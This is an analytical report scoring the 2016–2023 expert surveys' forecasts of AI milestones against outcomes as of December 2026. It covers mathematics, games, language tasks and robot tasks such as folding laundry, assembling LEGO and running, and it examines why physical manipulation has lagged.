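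The Riemann proof falls short on the survey's condition of no further human input. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right comparable situation for the full problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In one of the steps that amazed him most, Claude proposed how long a certain chain of constructions should be.

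Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. OpenAI's September run gives this view some support, because the agents had the Riemann hypothesis on their list and did not solve it. But that run was short, and Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with an OpenAI result announced a month later, on 6 October. A new attempt without a mathematician might have gone differently. In any case, the survey's question required only one problem from the list, and the Navier–Stokes result had already met that requirement.

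The ESPAI respondents were wrong by several decades, but forecasters with far more recent information than was available in 2016 were surprised too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 a week before the announcement. Williams reports that a panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

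### Games

Only one of the survey's eight game tasks has clearly been met, though many people believe AI met them early, probably because of its famous victories. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, two months before the survey opened. The survey therefore asked when AI would win at Go after no more practice than a person gets, instead of simply when it would win. Several of the other game questions had similar restrictions.

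| Task | 50% date | Verdict | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, well enough to win the World Series | Start of 2020 | Met, July 2019 | Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| StarCraft II, from a video of the screen | Mid-2022 | Not met | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, without using video |
| Angry Birds, new levels | Mid-2019 | Not met, hardly attempted | Small academic contests |
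| All Atari games | Spring 2025 | Disputed | Agent57 beat human scores on 57 games |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | Start of 2023 | Not met | EfficientZero, with two hours of play |
| Any new computer game within 10 minutes | Late 2028 | Not met | No known test under this limit |
| Go with human-sized training | Start of 2034 | Not met, hardly attempted | AlphaGo Zero, with 4.9 million games |
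| Explaining a machine's moves | Summer 2026 | Disputed | Language models' explanations |

**Poker.** Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against professionals in 2019 and won convincingly. All three judges whom Alexander consulted counted the milestone as met. Pluribus began every hand with the same number of chips, whereas a tournament player's stack rises and falls. But the milestone required only play good enough to win the World Series of Poker, and even the best player needs luck to win it. The forecast was about half a year too late. The 2022 respondents gave a median answer of 2027, so many of them evidently did not know that a program had already done it.

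**StarCraft.** The AI had to beat the best players of this fast strategy game at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". Google DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. But the game software gave it a list of the units and their positions, and it could see everything visible on the map at once. When DeepMind gave it a view more like a human player's, it lost a live game to Komincz. The final version, in October 2019, outranked 99.8% of active players but not the very best. It still did not work from video.

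DeepMind then stopped. It had also limited how fast AlphaStar could act to keep the contest fair, which the survey did not require. With faster play and an added image-recognition system, AlphaStar might well have met the survey's wording within a year. The task was probably feasible by its 2022 date, but nobody has demonstrated it.

**Angry Birds**, a game in which the player knocks down towers with a catapult, had the earliest 50% date of all the 2016 tasks. Alexander found that it was also the only task whose 90% date had passed without success. Most entrants in the annual contest are small university teams, so the delay may only reflect a lack of effort.

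**Atari.** In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual research test, five years before the forecast date. Atari's console had several hundred games, so whether this met the milestone depends on whether "all Atari games" means the research set or the whole catalogue. Alexander's table marks both of the survey's Atari milestones as unmet, unlike the count by Zhang and colleagues.

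Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play, about 41 years at 60 frames a second, to beat the human score at its hardest game, a skiing game. The other Atari task allows only 20 minutes of play. EfficientZero, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley presented in 2021, beat the human scores on at least half of 26 games after two hours of play, six times the limit. The opponents in the survey's task were novices, who would be easier to beat, so a version of this task may be achievable.

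**Go.** The survey estimated that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo about 100 million, 2,000 times as many. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to surpass the version that had beaten Lee, which is still nearly 100 times too many. Go programs have since become much stronger and cheaper to train, but few researchers have tried to make one that learns from as few games as Lee played.

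**Explaining moves.** Alexander dated this milestone to 2022, when chatbots began to give fluent reasons for moves. A chatbot can meet the survey's requirement for an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman". But the explanation must also account for the machine's own choice, and a chatbot commenting on another program's move may invent a plausible reason.

### The remaining tasks

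The next table gives the other 20 tasks. The 2021 and 2022 dates for meeting a milestone come from Alexander. Five of the tasks were new in 2023. Respondents that year thought that building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model each had at least an even chance of being feasible for AI by 2028.

| Task | 50% date | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy factual questions | Summer 2023 | Met, 2022 | Language models with web search |
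| Open-ended factual questions | Early 2026 | Met, 2022 | ChatGPT and similar models |
| Questions with no definite answer | Mid-2026 | Met, 2022 | ChatGPT and similar models |
| Phone banking | Summer 2024 | Disputed | Voice systems handle routine calls; unusual requests are less certain |
| New language from one bilingual text | Early 2033 | Not met | Known tests also supplied a grammar or word list |
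| New language from subtitled films | Mid-2026 | Not met | No known test with films alone |
| Transcribing speech in noise | Spring 2024 | Met, 2022 | OpenAI's Whisper |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | Mid-2025 | Disputed | Voices fool ordinary listeners; the question requires an expert |
| Grouping unfamiliar images | 2020 (median answer) | Met, 2021 | Image models sort classes they were not trained on |
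| Recognising an object seen once | Late 2025 | Disputed | Models may have seen similar objects in training |
| Showing a scene from a new angle | Early 2028 | Met, 2021 | Software builds 3D scenes from video |
| Top 40 song | Late 2027 | Disputed | AI songs have topped smaller charts |
| Imitating a particular artist | Spring 2027 | Disputed | Convincing imitations, often with human songwriting |
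| Learning to sort long lists | Summer 2022 | Disputed | AI can write sorting programs; the question concerns learning to sort |
| Payment website | By 2028 | Met, by 2026 | Coding agents build complete sites |
| Fine-tuning a language model | By 2028 | Met, by 2026 | Agents have improved models' benchmark scores |
| Finding and patching a security flaw | By 2033 | Met, 2025 | Autonomous systems in a US government contest |
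| Machine learning study and paper | Late 2042 | Disputed | Accepted AI-written papers had some human help or a lower bar |
| Replicating a machine learning paper | Late 2035 | Disputed | Depends on how complete a replication must be |
| Physical laws of a virtual world | Spring 2031 | Disputed | Programs find equations in data, but often do not choose the experiments |

The surveys also asked about one occupation that is clearly not physical, AI researcher. In 2016 the median predictions by region ranged from 80 years in Europe to almost 124 in North America, according to Grace and colleagues. This milestone has not been met, because no machine does the whole job unaided, but those predictions look very late after the mathematical results of 2026.

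### The pattern by type of task

| Type of task | Met | Disputed | Not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Speech, images and music | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Programming and machine learning | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Mathematics and physics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Games | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| All non-physical tasks | 15 | 12 | 8 | 35 |
| Physical tasks | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

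AI's results on the game tasks look more like its results on the physical tasks than on the other non-physical ones. If every disputed case were decided in AI's favour, AI would have met three of the eight game tasks and 24 of the other 27 non-physical tasks. The results therefore do not divide simply between mental and physical tasks.

Five of the eight unmet non-physical tasks (two of the translation tasks, Go, the 20-minute Atari task and the ten-minute test on a new game) limit what the AI may learn from. AI has done best where it could learn from as much text, code or practice as its developers could supply.

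## How the physical forecasts moved and how they score

All three ESPAI rounds included questions about laundry, LEGO, the 5 km race, truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, so readers can compare those forecasts over seven years. House wiring first appeared in 2023, so there is no earlier forecast to compare.

### Later dates in 2022

Most of the predicted dates became later after 2016. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts with the 2016 ones for 18 tasks and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Alexander listed the median answers for all 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022, and 27 moved later, including those for the three robot tasks.

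| Task | 2016 median answer | 2022 median answer | Later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 5.5 years (about 2021) | 5 years (2027) | 5.5 years |
| LEGO | 10 years (2026) | 5 years (2027) | 1 year |
| 5 km race | 10 years (2026) | 10 years (2032) | 6 years |

The move to a later date made the race forecast less accurate. A robot met that milestone in April 2026, within about two months of the 2016 median date. The 2022 respondents' date was about six years too late, even though they had six more years of evidence. For laundry, the later date was an improvement, since the earlier forecast of 2021 had already passed without a success.

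The 2022 answers may contain little information about the individual tasks. Of the 32 median answers, 16 were exactly five years and another six were exactly ten. Respondents gave five years for laundry, LEGO and the Putnam competition, and also for winning at poker, which a program had done in 2019. Alexander suspects that people without a worked-out view choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, and give the same number whenever someone asks. If everyone did this, each predicted date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The typical date moved three years later, but the dates for laundry and the race moved almost six.

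The combined forecasts for the three occupations were also later in 2023 than in 2016. Grace and colleagues show the 2023 dates in a chart without printing most of the years, but the order of the milestones narrows the possible dates. Truck drivers come between one task that respondents expected to take more than ten years and another they expected to take about 12, so the date is between late 2033 and late 2035. The 2016 survey's date was 2027, so the forecast moved roughly six to nine years later over seven years. The 2023 date for surgeons is later than 2053. Laundry, LEGO and the race, in that order, all have dates before the end of 2033.

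These changes partly reflect differences in who answered. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Surveying more conferences in 2023 made almost no difference, though. For each of the six physical milestones, authors from the two original conferences and authors from the new ones gave dates within three months of each other.

The 2019 survey seems to break the pattern, because Zhang and colleagues found their respondents more optimistic about LEGO than those of 2016. Two changes they made could each produce this result even if opinions about robots had stayed the same. They recalculated the 2016 date by their own method, which moved it about ten years later, and they reworded the question to allow specialized hardware.

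### From 2022 to 2023

Between 2022 and 2023, the general trend in the forecasts reversed. Of the 32 repeated tasks, 21 had earlier predicted dates and 11 had later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

Grace and colleagues tested the changes among respondents who gave a number of years for a 50% chance. They compared trimmed means of the expected wait, which leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. The surveys were about 15 months apart, so a wait 1.25 years shorter in the second survey would give the same calendar date. The last column accounts for this gap.

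| Milestone | Fall in expected wait | 95% range | Implied change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 0.7 years | −3.4 to 4.7 | 0.6 years later |
| LEGO | −0.4 years | −2.6 to 1.7 | 1.7 years later |
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 | 1.4 years later |
| 5 km race | 3.5 years | 0.3 to 6.8 | 2.3 years earlier |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 | 2.2 years earlier |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 | 4.7 years earlier |

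The waits for laundry, LEGO and trucks did not clearly change. The waits for the race and for surgeons fell by only slightly more than chance would easily explain. The low end of the range for each fall is less than the 15 months that had passed, so the data don't establish that either date moved earlier. These were also among 39 such tests, of which about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if no opinion had changed.

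The combined forecast for truck drivers moved earlier, while this test suggests a slight move later. The two results can differ because the combined forecast also includes people who were given years and asked for probabilities.

### Whether the laundry date kept receding

The predicted date for laundry moved about five and a half years later between 2016 and 2022. The best estimate is that it moved about seven months later still by 2023, but the range runs from more than four years later to more than three years earlier, so the evidence is too imprecise to show which way it moved after 2022.

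A receding date is not necessarily a sign of poor judgement. Someone who learns that a milestone has not yet happened should normally move the date back. To see by how much, one can fit a gamma curve to the 2016 median answers for laundry, which were 2, 5.5 and 10 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. The best fit is close to

*F(t)* = 1 − e^(−*t*/2) · (1 + *t*/2 + *t*²/8)

where *t* is the number of years since the survey. By mid-2022, when *t* was about 6.1, the curve had reached 59%. The other 41% was spread over later years, and half of it lay before late 2024. A person with exactly the median view of 2016, who had since learned only that no robot could do the task, should therefore have expected to wait another two and a half years or so. The 2022 respondents said five.

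The combined forecast leads to a different conclusion because it includes people who thought laundry would take decades, which makes it much more spread out. It put about 52% probability on dates before mid-2022, and half of the remaining 48% on dates between then and about 2031. By that standard, the 2022 answer of 2027 was early. The respondents as a group gave a long delay a substantial probability, even though the typical individual did not.

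### The 2023 scoring

Rethink Priorities' February 2023 analysis was the first thorough attempt to score the 2016 forecasts. It used the median respondent's dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each task. The forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 tasks should have been achieved by then, and the analyst judged that ten had been, none of them among the three robot tasks.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Always saying 50% gives 0.25, and choosing at random among 10%, 50% and 90% gives about 0.36 on average, so the respondents did somewhat better than chance. They showed no strong lean towards optimism or pessimism, since the score worsened to 0.26 when the analyst multiplied all the predicted waits by 1.5 and to 0.29 when the analyst divided them by 1.5.

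Readers disputed several of the verdicts, and the analyst changed two, marking StarCraft II as unmet and explaining a machine's moves as met. Readers also disputed whether a language model could write a good history essay. Counting the essay as met would have moved the score from 0.21 to 0.24, and that change alone would have removed most of its advantage over always saying 50%. The translation verdict rested partly on the opinions of three of the analyst's bilingual friends.

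Nobody disputed the verdicts on the robot tasks, but scoring the forecasts could reveal very little because only four of the nine (three per task) had come due. These were the 10% dates for all three tasks and the 50% date for laundry, and none of the tasks had been achieved by those dates. A failure scores 0.01 on a 10% forecast and 0.25 on a 50% forecast, so the four averaged 0.07. Lower scores are better, so the robots' failures improved the respondents' score. A failure would be penalized much more heavily on the forecast of a 90% chance of a laundry robot within ten years, but that forecast did not come due until mid-2026.

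The method also left out the fixed-years group, whose earliest date was 2026. This group gives later forecasts on most of the surveys' questions, so the score covers only the half of the sample that tends to predict earlier dates.

Alexander graded the same forecasts later in 2023 and at first found them impressively accurate. He also marked all three robot tasks as unmet, although his table gives the laundry standard as "the best humans" when the survey asked only for the median shop employee. He changed his mind about the respondents' skill because of the 2022 survey. AI had done nine tasks earlier than that survey's respondents predicted, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. The order in which they expected AI to do the tasks also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2. Luck could therefore explain much of a good score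 in 2023.

### Scoring the robot tasks in December 2026

The three robot tasks can now be scored with the same kind of answers. For each task, the table gives the probability *p* for early December 2026, about ten and a half years after the survey, from a gamma curve fitted to the median answers. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² for a task that was met and *p*² for one that was not.

| Task | Years for 10%, 50%, 90% | Probability by December 2026 | Verdict | Squared error |
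|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | 90% | Not met | 0.810 |
| LEGO | 5, 10, 15 | 57% | Not met | 0.325 |
| 5 km race | 5, 10, 20 | 52% | Met | 0.230 |
| All three | | 2.0 tasks expected | 1 task met | 0.455 on average |

The average score of 0.455 is far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The laundry forecast accounts for well over half of the total error. The other two forecasts were close to even odds, so their scores could not be very good or very bad.

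The combined forecast scores better than the median answers. Its probabilities for December 2026, estimated from its published dates, are about 67% for laundry, 57% for LEGO and 47% for the race, which add up to 1.7 expected successes. Its Brier score of about 0.35 is still worse than that of always saying 50%, but by half as much as the median answers' score. Including the sceptics' answers helped mainly on laundry, where the typical respondent had been too confident.

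A score for a single date can also exaggerate a near miss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that happens one week after the date in the question. The forecast gets the full penalty, though most people would call it close. If a robot folds shirts at a shop employee's pace in 2027, the 90% forecast for laundry will have missed by about a year, but its error for December 2026 will be the same as if the robot had taken until 2060.

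### What three linked tasks can show

With only three tasks, one success instead of two is no real evidence that the respondents were too optimistic about robots. If the probabilities in the table were exactly right and the tasks were independent, one or none of the three would still be met about 26% of the time.

If the tasks were independent, the median answers would imply a 0.10 × 0.43, or about 4%, chance that both laundry and LEGO would still be unmet. But both depend on progress in manipulation. If LEGO was bound to fail whenever laundry did, the chance rises to 10%, the same as for laundry alone. The combined forecast gives 14% and 33% for the same two cases. The median answers on manipulation therefore look too confident, while the combined forecast is still quite compatible with what happened.

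The race depends much less on manipulation, and averaging it with the other physical tasks hides a difference in the errors. The respondents' predicted dates were about right or too late for running and too early for laundry. Three tasks with a different balance of running and folding would have produced a different score.

### One question, two scores

A forecast's score can depend as much on how the question was asked as on what robots did. The 2016 fixed-years group directly estimated the chance of success within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The table compares this group's median answers, from 16 people for laundry and 22 for LEGO, with the chances implied by the other group's dates.

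| Group | Laundry by mid-2026 | LEGO by mid-2026 | Brier score for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for dates | 90% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Asked for probabilities | 55% | 58% | 0.32 |

Researchers drawn at random from the same pool thus get very different scores for the same two events. The whole gap comes from laundry, and LEGO narrows it slightly. The people asked for probabilities were slightly more optimistic about LEGO, the reverse of the usual pattern, but with so few people that may be chance.

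Asking for dates usually produces earlier forecasts than asking for probabilities, and the effect is strong in larger samples. In 2023, respondents asked for dates expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked for probabilities. In the 2019 survey, asking for dates shortened the predicted wait for human-level AI by 57%. A forecaster with a settled belief would give the same answer either way, so many respondents were probably forming their beliefs as they answered.

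The framing would also have affected the 2023 results if the scoring had included everyone. If the 55% chance of a laundry robot within ten years is spread at a constant risk *r*, so that the chance of success by year *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*), then *r* is about 0.08 and the chance by February 2023 is 41%. The curve fitted to the other group's dates gives 65%, which puts the two groups on opposite sides of 50%.

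### Judging what a lab could have done

Every score above relies on public demonstrations, although ESPAI asked only whether a task was feasible. Rethink Priorities therefore looked for a public success up to one year after each forecast date. This works when a capable lab is attempting the task, but if nobody is, it counts a feasible task as infeasible and makes the forecast look too early.

The analyst acknowledged the problem and made a rough guess that if the top labs had set out a year earlier to do four neglected tasks (laundry, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task and Go with limited practice), there was a 40–50% chance they would have managed two of them by early 2023. That now looks generous for laundry. Several well-funded companies have worked on folding since then, and in 2026 the best published times for a T-shirt were still around two minutes, so the labs probably could not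 have done the laundry task with a year of work in 2022.

By the same rule, the result for December 2026 can't be final before December 2027, and it depends on the laundry task. If a demonstration in the next year shows that the task was already feasible, two of the three robot tasks will have been met, as the median answers implied. The Brier score would then fall from 0.455, much worse than always saying 50%, to about 0.19, which is clearly better.

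Scoring laundry with a probability that it is already feasible, instead of a yes or no, allows for this doubt. If that probability is 50%, laundry's expected error is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41, and the expected score for the three tasks is 0.32. The expected score drops to 0.25 only if the probability is about 77%. That seems too high when the best home robot would have to more than double its speed, so the median answers still look overconfident, though less so than under the raw score.

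The same doubt hardly affects the other two tasks, because the LEGO task is probably more than a year's work away and a robot has already run the race distance fast enough.

### A newer panel

More recent forecasting projects often separate robots from other AI, which avoids one ambiguity in the ESPAI questions about human-level performance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters with strong records. The panel covers robotics and artificial general intelligence (AGI) in separate waves of questions. It defines AGI as outperforming very good professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation" at no more than five times the cost.

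In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the median date if that happened was 2050. The 2023 ESPAI respondents had given 2047 for machines that could do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The panel's date was three years later, even though its definition leaves out all physical work. One would expect that to make the date earlier, despite other differences in the definitions, such as the panel's requirement for a commercial product and majority agreement.

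The institute has also described scenarios to its panel, including one in which AI progress is slow until the end of 2030. Even in that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. The robots are slower than most people, need a consistent environment and sometimes need human guidance.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that experts disagree about these assumptions, so the survey should not treat them as a minimum. It cites an expert panel from 2020 and 2021, which estimated that within ten years machines could take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. It also cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expects that a general-purpose humanoid for household chores will need about another decade of progress.

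Experts had no option slower than the slow scenario, so those who chose it may not expect a robot that can load a dishwasher by 2030. At least for clothes, the scenario's assumptions no longer look demanding, since Memo worked in 20 homes in 2026 with hardly any remote control. Jonas's forecast is compatible with that result, because a general-purpose robot would have to do many chores besides folding.

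## Explanations for slow progress on physical tasks

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The survey results look like an extreme case of it, since AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for generations but no robot has folded shirts as fast as a shop employee.

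Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have perceived and moved for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so the skills that feel effortless may be the most complex ones people have. This is a reason to expect physical tasks to be hard for robots, but engineers can't use it to work out what a robot lacks. It also fits the record only partly. Handling objects remains difficult, but software now recognises objects well and a robot has run faster than the best humans.

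The errors in the forecasts also need explaining. The 2016 respondents expected a laundry robot about four years before an AI that could write a good history essay, but the essay came first. The difficulty of physical tasks can explain these errors only to the extent that respondents underestimated it. The result was also surprising partly because language models improved faster than expected, which no fact about robots can explain.

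### Robot data has to be made

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. Any passage can serve as a training example, because the model learns to predict the next word, which the passage already contains. A robot's training example has to pair camera images with the movements that followed. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable public text and finds no comparable stock of robot recordings.

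Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything that goes into training a large model of text and images. The largest set of remotely controlled robot data reported by then came to about one year. A rough calculation supports the first figure, since 20 trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take about 119,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night.

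Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts it will happen soon. Teleoperation is a slow way to collect data, since each hour of it requires a trained person and a robot for an hour. The operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Several groups have therefore recorded people instead. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used video from head-mounted cameras and software that estimated hand positions. The Chinese company Xiaomi had people work with handheld grippers (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). Generalist, whose robot copied small LEGO structures, uses wearable devices. The company reported having 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025 (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*) and over 500,000 by April 2026 (*GEN-1*).

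| Data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated set in Goldberg's estimate, 2025 | About 8,800 | 1 |
| Head-camera video (Zheng and colleagues) | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Handheld grippers (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*) | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| Wearable devices, November 2025 (Generalist AI) | 270,000 | 31 |
| Wearable devices, April 2026 (Generalist AI) | Over 500,000 | 57 |
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | About 880 million | 100,000 |

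The gap is still more than a thousandfold. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours of recordings a week in late 2025, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 1,700 years. But closing it may not be necessary, because many robot models, including Xiaomi's, start from a network already trained on text and pictures and need the new recordings mainly to learn movement.

### How much more data helps

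Zheng and colleagues tested whether robots improve predictably with more data, as language models did. They trained copies of a model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video and measured how badly each predicted people's hand movements. The error *L* fell along a nearly perfect line:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln *D*

*D* has to be in thousands of hours, since the formula would otherwise give negative errors for the larger sets. Each doubling of the data lowered the error by about 0.002. After a little further training on a robot, the average score on five tasks rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most, where 1 means complete success. The line can't continue forever, because it would reach zero error at a few million hours.

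*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern between 200 and 3,000 hours of robot data, and Generalist AI found one in its much larger collection. But a lower prediction error is only indirect evidence of skill. Zheng and colleagues found that it closely tracked their robot's performance, but the surgical robot in Seoul strained more dangerously as its predictions improved.

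Xiaomi measured success directly on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in rooms the robot had never been in. All versions of the model had the same final training but different amounts of earlier training on recordings from handheld grippers. The robot succeeded 26% of the time without the earlier training, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, and 75% with 20,000 hours. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added six percentage points.

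That doubling cut failures from 31% to 25%, or by about a fifth. If every further doubling cut them by the same proportion, the robot would need 15 more doublings, for a total of about 650 million hours, to reach 99% success. This is 75,000 years of recordings, close to Goldberg's figure. But the estimate depends heavily on how much the last doubling helped. If it had added ten points instead of six, about 15 million hours would be enough.

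A robot needs far less data when it can practise the exact task. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), Generalist AI reports average success rates of 19% for a model with no earlier training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task. Its successor, GEN-1.5, needs only one demonstration, but IoT Tech News (2026) describes its success rates as modest.

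So developers already seem to have enough data for many tasks that they choose in advance. A lack of data is a bigger obstacle when developers can't predict what the robot will face, as with "any LEGO set" or a house that a plumber has already worked on. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of research on handling objects, expresses doubt that anyone can collect data for every task.

Precision makes the problem much worse. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated robot learn to put a square peg in a square hole and varied the gap between them. Their fitted curve for the number of demonstrations *N* needed for 90% success is

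log₂ *N* = 28.6 / (*P* − 2.35) + 7.4

where *P* is the gap in millimetres. (The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its fits agree with each other only in base 2.) With a 10 mm gap, the robot needs about 2,300 demonstrations. With 5 mm it needs about 300,000, and with 4 mm about 29 million. The last two figures are extrapolations, since the actual training sets were far smaller.

Under the formula, the number of demonstrations needed becomes infinite at 2.35 mm. Adding a camera at the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered this limit, so it is a property of the whole system rather than of the task. The exact numbers apply to one learning method in one simulator, but they suggest why data has helped so much more with folding, which tolerates errors of a centimetre or more, than with LEGO, which needs sub-millimetre accuracy.

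### Why running came before handling

The running robots had no shortage of data, because they could practise in simulation. Goldberg points out that simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. The result of a grasp depends on tiny changes in the object's shape, on friction between microscopically rough surfaces, and on exactly where those surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

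A simulation of running mainly has to accurately model the robot's own body, which its makers designed and can measure, and the contact between hard feet and hard ground, whereas a simulation of housework would have to accurately model every shirt, plate and plug. Running also tolerates small errors better, because a robot whose foot lands a centimetre off can correct with the next step, while a plug that is a centimetre off doesn't go in. Developers can easily write a reward for speed and staying upright, but it is much harder to write one for folding clothes neatly.

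Hardware widened the difference between running and manual tasks. Motors can turn joints faster than muscles can, so engineers could build a leg better than a runner's, but nobody has built a hand better than a person's. Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Hands with jointed fingers have not been strong or durable enough for industrial work.

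Skill at handling objects is also hard to transfer from one robot to another. As Fung explained in Robohub, a fixed arm can reach across a table without falling over, but a humanoid has to shift its hips and feet to keep its balance, and its fingers may grip differently. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled over a million recordings from 22 types of robot to find out which learned skills transfer between robots.

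The game tasks are a cleaner test of the data explanation because they involve no hands, motors or friction. AI became superhuman at Go with millions of practice games, but nobody has shown that it can do so with the 50,000 games a human champion might play. Limited experience can therefore slow AI progress even without hardware problems.

Driving fits the explanation less well. Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles and still made serious mistakes in a construction closure. Their developers had plenty of data, but most of it came from ordinary driving.

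### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in September 2025 that robots were learning from the wrong kind of data. He said AI learned speech, images and text so well partly because engineers already knew which parts of the signal mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out how much of a voice they could discard while keeping it intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so a robot that learns from videos of people misses much of what they were doing.

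The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

The LEGO experiments support the argument. Yu and colleagues' robot succeeded much less often when they ran it without force readings and changed nothing else. Wiring a house would probably depend on touch even more, because an electrician has to feel whether a screw has gripped the wire.

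Difficulties with touch explain much less of the slow progress on folding laundry. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force, little control of the fingers and a precision of only 1–3 cm, and that a robot can see whether it has a good grip. This is consistent with robots having come closer to the survey's standard on folding than on any other handling task.

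Surgery is evidence against the strong claim that delicate work always requires touch. For more than twenty years, the da Vinci robot gave surgeons no sense of the forces at its instruments, and they still operated well by watching how the tissue moved. But those surgeons had already learned about tissue with their own hands, so their success doesn't show that a machine could learn the same skill from video.

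Zheng and colleagues challenged the argument more directly. Their robot had hands with 22 controllable joints, and it learned to separate one card from a tightly stacked deck, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid with a syringe. They list three cameras and the robot's joint positions as its inputs, but no touch sensors. Joint positions carry some information about contact, because a finger that meets an object stops short of where the motor was sending it. The robot was also far from reliable, so the result shows that a robot can attempt such tasks without touch sensors, but not whether it needs them to do the tasks well.

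Researchers have started to collect the missing touch data. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues recorded 100 hours of work with touch sensors and tested a touch-responsive robot on 12 real tasks. In November 2026 a subsidiary of the Chinese company Ant Group released a touch model trained on nearly 5,000 hours of data from three kinds of sensor, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026). This dataset is only about 1% of the size of Generalist's collection, but it weakens the claim that nobody can record touch at scale.

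### Mistakes and speed

One explanation is that failed attempts are harder to discard in physical tasks than in digital ones. Someone who gets a bad draft from a chatbot can delete it and ask again. If a system solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a computer can check each answer, 50 independent attempts give a 99.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995). OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents on the Millennium problems, and it didn't matter how many of them failed. A surgical robot can't rely on repeated attempts in this way, because cutting the wrong artery even once could seriously harm the patient.

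Oana Jinga, co-founder of the warehouse robot company Dexory, said in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that a chatbot's mistake stays on a screen until a person acts on it, while a robot's mistake could kill somebody. Dexory sells the data its robots collect, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the point is sound.

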